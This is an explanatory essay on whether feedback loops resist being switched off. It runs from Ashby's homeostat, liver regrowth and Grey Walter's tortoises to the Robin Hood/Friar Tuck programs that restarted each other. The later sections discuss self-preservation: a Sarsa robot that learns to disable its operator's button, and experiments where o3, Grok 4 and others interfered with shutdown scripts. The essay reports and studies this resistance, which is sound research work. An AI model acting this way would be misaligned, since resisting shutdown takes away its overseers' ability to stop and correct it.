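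In a second experiment, Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and joined them crosswise. After the nerves regrew, the arm was very clumsy at first, but the monkey eventually moved about almost normally.

According to Ashby, for the part of the brain that issues commands, a crossed nerve is no different from a lever that now has to be pushed instead of pulled. A reversal in the brain can compensate for either. The muscles and nerves stay crossed, just as the homeostat's connection stayed reversed.

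This works only if a failed movement disturbs the brain enough to change its connections, which Ashby acknowledges is an assumption. It does not hold everywhere in the nervous system. According to the National Academies' memoir *Roger Wolcott Sperry*, Sperry's experiments between 1941 and 1946 showed that the motor system of rats was hard-wired and that training could not modify it after such transplants. In one experiment, he crossed the sensory nerves of a rat's hind legs. When he pinched one foot, the rat pulled back the other, and it continued to do so. These rats had the same kind of damage as the monkey but behaved like the wrongly connected automatic pilot.

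Even when reorganization restores a task, it may be correcting something else. Di Paolo built robots that moved towards light and then swapped their left and right sensors. The robots could no longer find the light, but eventually regained the ability. The connections between their artificial neurons changed when a neuron's activity became too high or too low. Swapping the sensors disturbed this activity, and the connections kept changing until it was stable again. The robots had evolved to be internally stable while approaching light, so stability and the ability to find light recovered together, but the connections changed only in response to the neurons' activity.

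Ashby's slow loop responds when variables essential to survival, such as body temperature, go out of bounds. Di Paolo also asks how they can do so without killing the animal. Ashby answers that the limits that trigger a change must lie well inside the limits of survival. An animal that learns by trial and error then has some room for mistakes, but each failed attempt uses up part of it. Like any supervisor, the slow loop must act in time, but its first few actions may be useless.

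### Regrowing a liver

When a surgeon removes two thirds of a rat's or mouse's liver, the organ returns to its original size within about 7 to 10 days. The remaining lobes enlarge to replace the lost tissue, but the organ does not regain its former shape because the removed lobes do not grow back. This still counts as restoration because the new tissue does the same work as the old. The liver takes part in many of the body's feedback loops, including those for blood sugar and bile acids, and its regrowth restores those loops' capacity to control what they regulate.

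The body can correct the loss as an error only if something depends on how much liver is left. *Post-hepatectomy liver regeneration in the context of bile acid homeostasis* describes a setpoint for the ratio of liver weight to body weight, which physiologists call the hepatostat. Cells keep dividing until the liver reaches this size. However, no known sensor measures the liver's weight, and *Bile Acid Flux Is Necessary for Normal Liver Regeneration* describes the hepatostat as the idea that some of the liver's functions regulate its size.

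One candidate signal is blood flow. The portal vein carries blood from the intestines to the liver, and after the operation more of it passes through each gram of remaining tissue, three times as much if the total flow stays the same and only a third of the liver is left. *Somatostatin and the “Small-For-Size” Liver* describes how this extra flow acts mechanically on the smallest blood vessels and leads to the release of a growth factor stored between the cells. The extra flow also brings the cells more substances from the intestines, and the level of bile acids rises.

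As the liver grows, each gram receives less blood and has fewer bile acids to process. Both signals therefore weaken as the shortfall disappears, like the error in any negative feedback loop.

Neither signal seems to be the whole explanation. Blocking most of the known signalling pathways delays regrowth, often considerably, but *Bile Acid Flux Is Necessary for Normal Liver Regeneration* reports that researchers have found no single signal that is both necessary and sufficient. *How Does a Single Cell Know When the Liver Has Reached Its Correct Size?* treats the question in its title as unsettled and distinguishes causes inside an organ from causes elsewhere in the body. The best-supported reading is that the body regulates the liver's capacity relative to demand through several overlapping signals, and that the liver's size follows from this.

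#### When too little is left to regrow

*Liver Regeneration* describes experiments in which researchers marked the liver cells of animals before removing part of the organ. The new cells descended from existing liver cells, not from other cells inside or outside the liver, so the tissue that grows back is the same kind as the tissue removed.

A simple model shows what follows from this. Let *M* be the liver's mass as a fraction of normal, and suppose that each remaining cell divides faster the larger the shortfall:

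$$\frac{dM}{dt} = g\,M\,(1-M)$$

With *g* set at 0.45 per day, a liver that starts at one third of its normal mass reaches 95% of that normal mass after eight days, in line with the experiments. But if a surgeon removes the entire liver, *M* is 0 and nothing grows back, even though the shortfall is at its maximum, because *M* multiplies the correction just as the switch state *s* multiplies the heater's power.

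The model overestimates recovery from very small remnants. It predicts that a thousandth of a liver would grow back in about three weeks, but an animal could not survive that long, because the remaining cells would also have to do the whole liver's work. *Post-hepatectomy liver regeneration in the context of bile acid homeostasis* notes that the liver's capacity to regrow is limited.

So the liver does resist partial removal, in the sense that losing tissue triggers growth that replaces it. It comes closer to resisting its own removal than anything else in this comparison. It can do this because the means of repair are spread through the whole organ, as they are in the tree that sprouts a new trunk. Ashby stated the general rule in an aphorism collected by the Cybernetics Society: "The fault cannot be in the part responsible for the repair." When a surgeon removes two thirds of the liver,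 the remaining third can still carry out the repair, but unplugging a heating controller leaves no working part that could do so.

### How much a recovery shows

Suppose an engineer disconnects a loop, comes back the next day, and finds the controlled variable at its usual value. How much more likely is it now that something has restored the loop? That depends on how often the variable would have recovered anyway. Say the engineer initially gave restoration a 20% chance, and the variable recovers in 95% of cases with restoration and in 80% without it, thanks to substitutes and reorganization. Then

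$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.80} = 0.23$$

and the recovery has raised the chance from 20% to only 23%. If the variable could recover in no other way, the same observation would settle the matter. Recovery is therefore weakest as evidence in systems with a lot of redundancy, and living bodies have a great deal of it.

Disturbing the system again can show that the loop is still missing. The dogs without a pressure reflex responded much more strongly to the drugs, although their average was nearly normal. But the room with the second heater responded to an open window just as the original room did, so the engineer would have to check the disconnected loop itself, for example by measuring the current through the main heater. Even if the loop were running again, something else might have restarted it, as happened with Reddit's autoscaler.

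## What protects the topmost loop from being switched off?

The device that restarts the heated room's controller is also a feedback loop, and it cannot detect its own shutdown. A second device could monitor the first and restart it, but nothing would monitor the second.

Adding levels only moves the problem to the new topmost loop. If no loop in a finite set supervises itself, directly or through others, at least one loop has no supervisor. A path from any loop to its supervisor, then to that loop's supervisor, and so on, never returns to an earlier loop, so it must end at a loop without a supervisor.

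Extra levels still help against accidents. Suppose each device fails silently about once in ten years and nobody inspects it. After five years, a lone device has a 39% chance of being dead, and the owner will find out only when the controller stops as well. Adding a second device to restart the first lowers the chance to 9%, because the first then stays dead only if the second has already failed. A third device lowers it to 1.4%.

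The extra devices do much less against a person who wants the heating off, because each adds only one more switch. With three devices, the person turns off the third, the second, the first and then the controller, and nothing comes back on. The order matters, since somebody who starts with the controller will find it running again within a minute.

Engineers usually stop adding levels when they reach a part so simple that it rarely fails. On a Linux computer, systemd can restart a crashed web server, and a hardware watchdog timer can restart the computer if systemd hangs. Nothing in the computer restarts the timer. Owners often want it that way, because they need to be able to switch the machine off.

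People have tried two ways of protecting the topmost loop. One is to connect the chain of loops into a circle, so that every loop has a supervisor. The other is to build a loop that regulates the things it needs to run.

### Robin Hood and Friar Tuck

The best-known example of mutual supervision is a story about two programs from the mid-1970s. It appears in *The Meaning of 'Hack'*, a section that the Jargon File (2003), a collection of programmers' slang and lore, lists under "Hacker Folklore". The story doesn't include the names of the people involved, and its details may have been embellished in retelling.

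*A Classic Tale* (Bennett, 1995), a forwarded e-mail, gives a full version of the Robin Hood and Friar Tuck story. Staff at Motorola found a security flaw in a multi-user Xerox operating system and reported it, but Xerox did nothing for months. To show how serious the flaw was, they wrote two programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, which ran in the background on Xerox's development computer in California. The programs made tapes rewind in the middle of jobs and made the card reader sort every deck of punched cards into two piles.

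Xerox's developers found the programs and stopped Robin Hood. Friar Tuck detected this and started a new copy within a few milliseconds. Robin Hood did the same for Friar Tuck. According to Bennett, the developers could remove the pair only by stopping both at the same moment, which was very difficult, or by crashing the whole system.

They crashed the system, and both programs came back when it restarted. The programs had altered the stored copy of the operating system and added themselves to the list of programs that it starts automatically. The startup procedure then restored them from that list, much as Reddit's package manager restored the autoscaler from its record. Mutual supervision can't explain their return, since neither program was running after the crash.

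The developers finally removed the running programs and the altered record together by starting the computer from a clean tape and reinstalling the core of the operating system.

Even if the episode is made up, its mechanism is ordinary. Each program met the five conditions for counteracting the other's shutdown until a single event stopped both.

### How fast an operator would have to be

Suppose two programs each restart the other within 5 seconds of its removal. An operator who removes one of them every 10 seconds will never shut down both, because the removed program is running again at least 5 seconds before the next removal and can restart its partner. One of the two may be missing for up to half the time.

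A faster operator has a chance. If each program checks on the other every 5 seconds and replaces it at once, and the operator removes the two programs *g* seconds apart, the probability that the second removal comes before the next check is

$$P = 1 - \frac{g}{5} \qquad (g \le 5)$$

The chance of success is 80% if the two commands are one second apart, 20% if they are four seconds apart, and zero if they are five seconds apart. An operator who needs four seconds has about an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If the programs check every 5 milliseconds, a person typing the commands has no chance of success, but another program that issues them a millisecond apart would succeed 80% of the time.

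The operator may also be able to avoid the race. If each program checks only whether the other is on the computer's list of jobs, the operator can suspend one without triggering a restart, because a suspended job stays on the list. The operator can then suspend the other and delete both. This would not work if the programs checked for each other's heartbeats, since a suspended program sends none.

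A larger group can form a ring in which each loop restarts the next. If only one loop out of *n* survives, it restarts its neighbour, the neighbour restarts the next, and the ring is complete after *n* − 1 restarts. With six loops and 5 seconds per restart, this takes 25 seconds.

A bigger ring is not much harder for a quick operator to remove. An operator who removes a loop every 2 seconds can work backwards round the ring, each time removing the loop that was about to replace the previous one. All six are gone after 10 seconds. If every loop can restart every other loop, the operator has to remove all six within 5 seconds, and at the same pace would remove only three. This protection requires 30 monitoring links instead of six.

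### What the loops have in common

Mutual supervision works very well against independent failures. If two programs each crash once a day at random and take 5 seconds to restart, both are down together about once in 24 years. But if they share a power supply that fails once a year, the supply stops both 24 times as often as their own crashes do. Making the programs more reliable or the restarts faster would hardly reduce how often both are down.

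Power is only one such dependency. Robin Hood and Friar Tuck also shared a computer, and a crash of that computer stopped both. Each needed a stored copy of the other's program to restart it. In the heated room, two devices that watch each other might have separate batteries, but if there is only one spare controller, somebody could take it.

Designers can remove shared dependencies by running the loops on separate computers in separate buildings, with separate power supplies and separate copies of the programs. The loops then depend on a network connection to monitor each other. If that connection fails while both loops are healthy, each detects the other as missing and may start a replacement, which leaves four loops instead of two.

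A ring has no topmost loop, but a dependency that all its loops share occupies the same position. Whoever controls that dependency can stop all the loops with a single action, leaving none to respond. The ring could protect itself against this only by regulating the dependency as well.

### Robots that recharged themselves

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built robots that were meant to do this with their batteries. He showed the first two, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in Bristol in December 1949 and called them tortoises. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland (2003) uses unpublished notes, photographs and circuit diagrams to reconstruct how they worked.

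A tortoise had a driving motor, a steering motor, a light sensor and an amplifier with two vacuum tubes. In the dark it wandered about while the sensor scanned the room. A moderate light made it stop scanning and drive towards the light, and a very bright light made it turn away. Recharging was supposed to work like this:

1. With a full battery, the amplifier is at its most sensitive. The 20-watt lamp in the tortoise's hutch counts as very bright, so the tortoise turns away.
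2. As the battery runs down, the amplifier becomes less sensitive, and the same lamp now counts as moderate.
3. The tortoise drives into the hutch, where the charger disables its movement.
4. When the battery is full, the charger releases the tortoise. The lamp repels it again, and it leaves.

This feedback loop controls the battery's charge. No separate instrument measures the charge, so Walter used the loss of sensitivity, which Holland describes as a quirk of the circuit, as the signal. But an equally bright lamp with no charger would attract a tortoise with a low battery just as strongly.

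The whole cycle probably never worked. Holland found no record of a fully successful run. In the newsreel sequence where Elsie heads straight for the hutch, somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering. The lamp later set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger. Walter admitted that most tortoises, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside".

A design like this is fragile. Suppose a tortoise starts to approach the lamp with 20 minutes of charge left, and the time it needs to find the hutch varies at random, averaging 15 minutes. It then runs out of power on the way in 26% of cases, and after three rounds 60% of tortoises have stopped for good. A tortoise needs charge to correct a lack of charge, so it can't make any correction once the battery is flat, when the error is largest. Similarly, a liver can't regrow after a surgeon has removed all of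 it.

#### The battery and the lever

Each tortoise had an on/off lever at the back. Pushing it forward supplied current to both motors and to the vacuum tubes. With the lever off, light had no effect on the tortoise and its wheels did not turn.

For a tortoise, the switch state *s* is therefore the product of two factors:

$$s = \ell \, b$$

Here *ℓ* is 1 when the lever is on, and *b* is 1 when the battery has enough charge to run the circuits. If either is 0, the tortoise stops.

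The loop protects *b* because the charge falls gradually, while the tortoise is still running and can reach the hutch. This is a limited form of resistance to shutdown. A falling charge precedes one kind of stop and sets off activity that tends to prevent that stop.

The loop does not regulate *ℓ*, because nothing in the tortoise measures the lever's position and no motor can move the lever back. Switching the tortoise off also removes the disturbance the loop corrects, since the motors and tubes no longer drain the battery. A tortoise switched off at 60% charge will still have nearly 60% the next day, while a running one would have to find the hutch repeatedly.

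### A thermostat in a cold cabin

The ordinary heating loop has no factor like *b*, because its controller works as well at 10 °C as at 20 °C. That changes if the room is a cabin and the controller's electronics work only above 5 °C. The loop then maintains one of the conditions it needs to run.

When it is 0 °C outside, the loop holds the cabin near 20 °C against ordinary draughts. But if open doors let out more than 3,500 W of heat, the cabin falls below 5 °C even with the heater at full power, and the controller stops. Closing the doors does not restart it, because the unheated cabin settles at 0 °C and the controller stays too cold to work until somebody warms it by hand.

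In the ordinary room, a disturbance changes the temperature and a shutdown changes *s*, and neither causes the other. But in the cabin, a severe disturbance causes a shutdown, so the loop prevents some shutdowns by opposing disturbances.

The wall switch is as unprotected as before, but using it can have a more lasting effect. If somebody turns the heating off for less than 3.9 hours, the loop resumes when they turn it back on. After 3.9 hours the cabin is below 5 °C, and the switch alone no longer restarts the loop.

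### Candle flames and bacteria

Several philosophers of biology think this kind of dependence separates organisms from thermostats. An organism's activity maintains the conditions that make the activity possible, whereas a thermostat in an ordinary room doesn't need the warmth it maintains to keep working.

*Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) begins with what happens to stable things when they are isolated from their surroundings. An atom stays as it is, but a candle flame goes out because it exists only while energy and matter flow through it. Such a process is far from thermodynamic equilibrium. Bickhard calls the flame self-maintaining because it contributes to this flow. It keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporizes wax, and sets up an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste.

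The flame has no other process to switch to when the wax runs low, but a bacterium does. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off again. Swimming helps to maintain the bacterium in the first situation and harms it in the second. Bickhard calls this switching recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself as conditions change.

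*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) approaches the same difference through the theory of autopoiesis, which defines living things as systems that continually produce their own components. A system either does this or falls apart, so the definition cannot distinguish doing better from doing worse. Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity. When an adaptive system nears the limits of its survival, it can distinguish changes that take it towards those limits from changes that take it away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. Bickhard objects that this adds a definition to the theory without explaining how the ability arises from the system's physics.

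#### Closure

In classical cybernetics, a goal is a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, so 20 °C is a goal of the heating loop. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that the goals of a self-maintaining system are the states in which it can continue to exist. In their view, the system's activity has a standard to meet because its existence depends on that activity, whereas the heating loop would exist just as well at 10 °C.

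Organizational closure is the circular dependence between a system and its activity. A flame has closure, but on the organizational account its parts have no functions, because its reactions all produce the same pattern. A cell builds distinct structures, such as its membrane, that contribute to maintaining it in different ways.

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, state the condition more precisely as closure of constraints. A constraint here is a structure that channels a flow of energy or matter, as the heart and blood vessels channel blood. Closure means that the constraints depend on one another for their existence. The heart's contractions keep blood circulating, and the circulation keeps the body alive, including the heart. A knife also has a purpose, but it comes from the knife's maker or user, and cutting bread does not maintain the knife.

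Closure, in which the parts of a system depend on one another in a circle, leaves no part at the top, but it doesn't by itself protect the system, because parts that depend on one another can't necessarily restart one another. The program Friar Tuck could replace Robin Hood when it stopped, but a brain can't build a new heart, and it starts dying within minutes of the heart stopping. Mutual dependence makes a system easier to stop unless the remaining parts can keep working long enough to repair the loss, as the rest of a liver can after part of it is removed.

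Closure also does not protect the system's outside supply. Mossio and colleagues stress that a self-maintaining system still depends on its environment and can maintain itself only where conditions allow. A bacterium can swim towards sugar, but boiling water destroys it before changing direction could help.

Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, questions whether a system's organization can give it goals that do not depend on an observer's point of view. The answer does not affect whether a loop corrects a shutdown. The bacterium tumbles when the sugar concentration falls, whether or not we are justified in saying that its goal is to find sugar.

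### Is the tortoise self-maintaining?

Walter's tortoise behaves more like the bacterium than the flame. It avoids the hutch lamp when its battery is full and approaches the lamp when the battery is low, and switching between these two activities should keep it running. It also roughly fits Di Paolo's description of adaptivity, although it responds to how low the charge is, not to whether the charge is falling.

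A robot differs from a living organism in what happens after it stops. Faggella (2015), in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, reports an interview in which Bickhard points out that a robot moves towards equilibrium as its battery runs down, but that each of its parts persists like a rock. Somebody can put a robot tortoise with a flat battery on a shelf, recharge it a year later and switch it on, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down.

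The five systems compare as follows:

| System | Does what it regulates or produces keep it running? | Can it switch to another activity? | What remains after it stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating loop in an ordinary room | No | No | The whole loop |
| Heating loop in the cold cabin | Yes, the warmth | No | The whole loop |
| Candle flame | Yes, the heat | No | A candle, but no flame |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | Yes, the charge | Yes | The whole tortoise |
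| Bacterium | Yes, its supply of food | Yes | A cell that decays |

Running out of energy interrupts both the tortoise and the bacterium, but in the bacterium the interruption soon becomes a removal, because the activity that stopped also maintained its parts. On Mossio and Bich's account, the tortoise lacks closure because charging its battery keeps it moving but does not produce or repair its wheels, motors or vacuum tubes.

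Even this difference has exceptions, because some living things stay intact while almost all their activity has stopped. Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years and then start growing, and clinics thaw human embryos after long storage in liquid nitrogen. How quickly a stopped system falls apart is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the conditions it is kept in.

### A robot that falls apart without power

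The best objection to drawing the line between organisms and machines is that engineers could build a machine that falls on the organisms' side. Schwitzgebel's *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* describes one in discussing whether AI systems could be conscious. A solar-powered robot moves towards light when its charge is low. It detects defective parts, orders replacements, checks that they are compatible and installs them. It has three processors, so that two can eject a faulty one and keep working until a new one arrives. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power.

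Unlike the tortoise, this robot maintains its parts as well as its charge through its own activity. One could object that it has the parts delivered instead of making them. Schwitzgebel answers that humans also need vitamins and amino acids their bodies cannot make, and adds that the robot could assemble a leg from three components.

Mossio and Bich concede in reply that if closure existed outside biology, this kind of intrinsic purpose would exist there too. But they think closure outside biology is very unlikely, because anything complex enough to achieve it would probably be alive or close to it. In the interview with Faggella, Bickhard likewise leaves open the possibility that people might one day build robots that are far from equilibrium.

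The reply is stronger against the robot as described than against the principle. Most of what maintains the robot is outside it, in the factories that make its processors and solar panels, and the robot does nothing to maintain those factories. A human body, by contrast, builds its own cells from simple chemicals. But this is a difference of degree, and it would narrow if a robot made more of its own parts. The philosophical claim therefore separates systems that maintain themselves from systems that do not, but it does not show that every machine must belong to the second group.

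The robot's self-maintenance gives it only limited protection against a shutdown. Because the robot falls apart without power, a shutdown is harder to reverse, but no harder to carry out. The robot has some protection against losing one processor, because the other two can order a replacement, a form of mutual supervision inside a single body. But all three processors share a power supply, so if somebody cuts it, the modules drop to the floor and no processor is left to order replacements.

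## Does a controller that learns come to register interruptions?

A heating controller follows the same rule every day, but a learning controller changes its rule according to how its earlier actions turned out. It therefore contains a second, slower loop. The inner loop acts on the world, and the outer loop, the learning algorithm, compares the results with its estimates and adjusts how the inner loop acts next. The homeostat's stepping switches were a crude outer loop, since they changed the settings whenever a magnet ran too far.

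An interruption can affect a learning algorithm only by changing the data it learns from. If somebody switches off a delivery robot every night but the robot records only its deliveries, the shutdowns don't affect what the algorithm learns. But if somebody switches the robot off halfway through a delivery and the robot records a failure, the algorithm may make that delivery less likely in future. The data also has to survive the interruption. A robot crushed on its first trip learns nothing from that trip, although its developers could use a copy of its data to train the next robot.

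### Two routes and an operator

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from numerical rewards. Many agents store an estimated value for each action, which is the total reward they can expect after taking it. They usually take the action with the highest value and occasionally try another. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both update a value *Q* in this way:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{target} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

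The difference in brackets is the error that the learning loop reduces, and *α* determines how far each update moves the value.

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes. Route B always gives a reward of 6. Route A leads to a gate, where the robot can go on and get 10 or turn back and get 0. If nobody interferes, both algorithms learn that A is worth 10, and the robot takes A. Then an operator starts forcing the robot to turn back at the gate on half of its trips.

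The algorithms use different targets when they update the value of A:

- Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, even if the operator forced it.
- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it.

When the operator forces the robot back, Sarsa's target for A is 0. If *α* is 0.1, the value of A drops from 10 to 9. On the other trips the target is 10, and the value rises partway back toward it. After *n* trips along A, the value averages 5 + 5 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. This average falls below 6 on the 16th trip and approaches 5. The robot then switches to B, where nobody interrupts it.

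With Q-learning, the target for A is 10 on every trip, because continuing is still the best action at the gate. The forced turns only confirm that turning back yields 0. The robot therefore keeps taking A, and the operator keeps turning it back half the time.

Q-learning can ignore these interruptions only because the robot records them as actions of its own. If the gate jammed on half the trips, going on would earn an average reward of 5, and Q-learning would switch to B as well. It would also switch if the operator interrupted exactly as before but the robot recorded each interruption as the end of the trip, with a reward of 0. An interrupted trip would then have no next action whose value could serve as the target, so the target would be 0 on half the trips and 10 on the others, and Q-learning would value A at 5.

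Now suppose the robot can also disable the operator's button on its way to the gate, at a cost of 1. Route A then reliably pays 9:

| Algorithm | A | B | A with the button disabled | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 5 | 6 | 9 | Disable the button |
| Q-learning, interruption recorded as an action | 10 | 6 | 9 | Take A and leave the button alone |
| Q-learning, interruption recorded as the end of the trip | 5 | 6 | 9 | Disable the button |

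If the robot can't disable the button, Sarsa abandons A only when the operator interrupts more than 40% of trips. The option to disable the button lowers that threshold to 10%. The robot doesn't need a sensor for the button or a rule about staying on in either case, because it only has to learn a lower value for one action than for another.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the general theory of this problem. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay in. The rewards are those of the two-route example divided by ten.

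Their remedy is to leave the robot's observations alone and temporarily override its behaviour. If *π* is the agent's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, then the behaviour it actually follows in situation *s* is

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a|s) = \theta\,I(s)\,\pi_{\text{forced}}(a|s) + (1-\theta\,I(s))\,\pi(a|s)$$

Here *s* is a situation, not the switch state, and *I*(*s*) runs from 0 to 1 and determines how often that situation calls for an interruption. At the gate, *I* is 0.5 and the forced policy is to turn back. The factor *θ* is the chance that an interruption takes effect once called for.

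An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias in its own policy. More exactly, for any rule about when to interrupt and any forced behaviour, there must be a schedule on which *θ* rises towards 1 while the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The agent must eventually choose as if it will never be interrupted again. The Sarsa robot fails because it takes B, which gives a reward of 6, when an uninterrupted trip along A would give 10.

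Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning passes. Its values converge to the correct ones whatever policy produced the data, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Sarsa fails because it learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including the forced part. It can be fixed with a small change. After an interruption, the modified algorithm draws an action from the agent's own policy and updates with that action's value instead of the forced action's. At the gate, the agent's own policy is to go on, so A keeps its value of 10, apart from a small reduction for the agent's occasional experiments.

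Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the idea roughly as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In feedback-loop terms, the interruption then produces no error.

#### What the guarantee costs

The factor *θ* has to rise slowly because an agent always stopped at the gate would never learn what lies beyond it. Some interruptions must therefore fail. For an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, Orseau and Armstrong use *θ* = 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, 7% of interruptions would still fail, which is a high failure rate for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether *θ* could rise faster.

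Safe interruptibility also reduces reward. With the operator at the gate, the Q-learning robot averages 5 per trip and the Sarsa robot averages 6. Sarsa has learned the better policy for a world with interruptions, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

If the operator turns the robot back because route A is dangerous, a robot that switches to B has learned something useful, while the Q-learning robot has to be turned back forever. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by assuming that the reward already describes the task correctly. Where that assumption fails, an agent should learn from interruptions, but the algorithm cannot separate the useful lesson from the harmful one, because the same low value for A that sends the robot to B also makes disabling the button worthwhile.

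The paper leaves two cases open. The first is policy search, a family of methods that adjust the agent's behaviour directly, without estimating a value for each action. A simple version that compares the average reward of whole trips would get 5 for A and 6 for B, and gradually come to favour B. Developers generally use methods from this family when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The second case is an interruption announced in advance, such as a shutdown every night at two. The designers would want the agent to prepare for it, for instance by putting down what it is carrying, but not to resist.

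### After the learning has stopped

Many systems no longer learn by the time people use them. If the developers freeze the Sarsa robot's values after it has switched to B, it will keep taking B even if the operator leaves and never returns. The robot learned this avoidance before the freeze, and later interruptions cannot strengthen or weaken it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If somebody changed a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Likewise, a frozen policy is an agent only together with the training process that produced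 it.

The developers are thus part of a still slower loop. They test several versions of a system, keep one and discard the others, which can favour resistance to shutdown even if no version ever learned from an interruption. If they test the Q-learning robot and the Sarsa robot with the operator at the gate and keep whichever earns more, they will keep the Sarsa robot, which earns 6 to the Q-learning robot's 5. To avoid this, they could compare earnings only on trips without interruptions, and separately reject any version that doesn't stop on command, which would make obeying the command part of the selection loop's reference value.

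Some evidence suggests that training changes how language models answer questions about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that when Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires in 2023, models with more training on human ratings more often expressed a preference against being shut down. But questionnaire answers are weak evidence about what a model would do.

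*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) directly tested whether trained objections to shutdown carry over to new situations. The researchers trained models on examples that argued against shutdown by pointing to losses such as unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, where a second model talked to each one for up to eight turns and a third scored the conversation from 1 to 10. In a conversation that scored 8, the model argued openly for its continued operation but did not refuse or deceive anybody. Because the researchers trained in this behaviour on purpose, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces it.

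### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, tested whether language models would allow a shutdown in the middle of a task. Each model worked on a series of maths problems on a computer it operated by typing commands. Partway through, it received a message that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut the computer down. The model could let that happen and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the script and continue.

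*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. In a larger study of 13 models, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs without such an instruction, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A line in the user's message telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

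#### The reply: ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offered a simpler explanation. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. The researchers rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

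| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the user's instructions | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if a message announces one | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

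The instructions that worked for Gemini also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, across 500 runs of each model. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

The 7% in the first row looks worse than Palisade's figures because Google DeepMind used a stricter measure. Palisade counted only runs in which the model got around the shutdown, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. That included attempts to save results or submit them early, although saving work before an announced shutdown is close to what Orseau and Armstrong would want from an agent.

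Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or keep its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication by one of its participants. The replication used Palisade's setup, and o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with the original instruction and in none with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

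#### Palisade's answer

Palisade also tried stricter wordings, including one that said allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that this lowered resistance in most models but did not eliminate it, and that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade concluded that ambiguous instructions could not be the whole explanation.

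Thorstad gives a very different figure, 2%, for Grok 4 under the strictest wording. The gap is probably due to where the instruction was placed. Thorstad's figures come from instructions in the user's message, and BlueDot notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, which a developer sets before the conversation. If placement does explain the gap, the same instruction can almost eliminate the behaviour or leave it unchanged, depending on where it appears.

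Google DeepMind also tested Palisade's stricter wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. The researchers took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to instructions, and as evidence against a strong drive to survive, though not against a mild preference. One reader of their post objected that the original instruction was hardly ambiguous, since a person told to do a maths quiz, and to let go of the pen if somebody takes it, would not hide the pen. The researchers answered that the situation is more like an escape room, where a player may think a voice announcing the end of the game is part of it.

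Palisade and Google DeepMind disagree less than the press coverage suggests. Palisade's preferred explanation is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions. Google DeepMind also attributes the interference to an attempt to finish the task. Clearer wording changes which instruction the model follows, while Palisade's account would explain why the model had put the task first. This training need not have included any interruptions. If developers reward a model for finishing despite broken tools and missing files, it may treat a shutdown notice as one more obstacle. Palisade says this explanation still needs testing.

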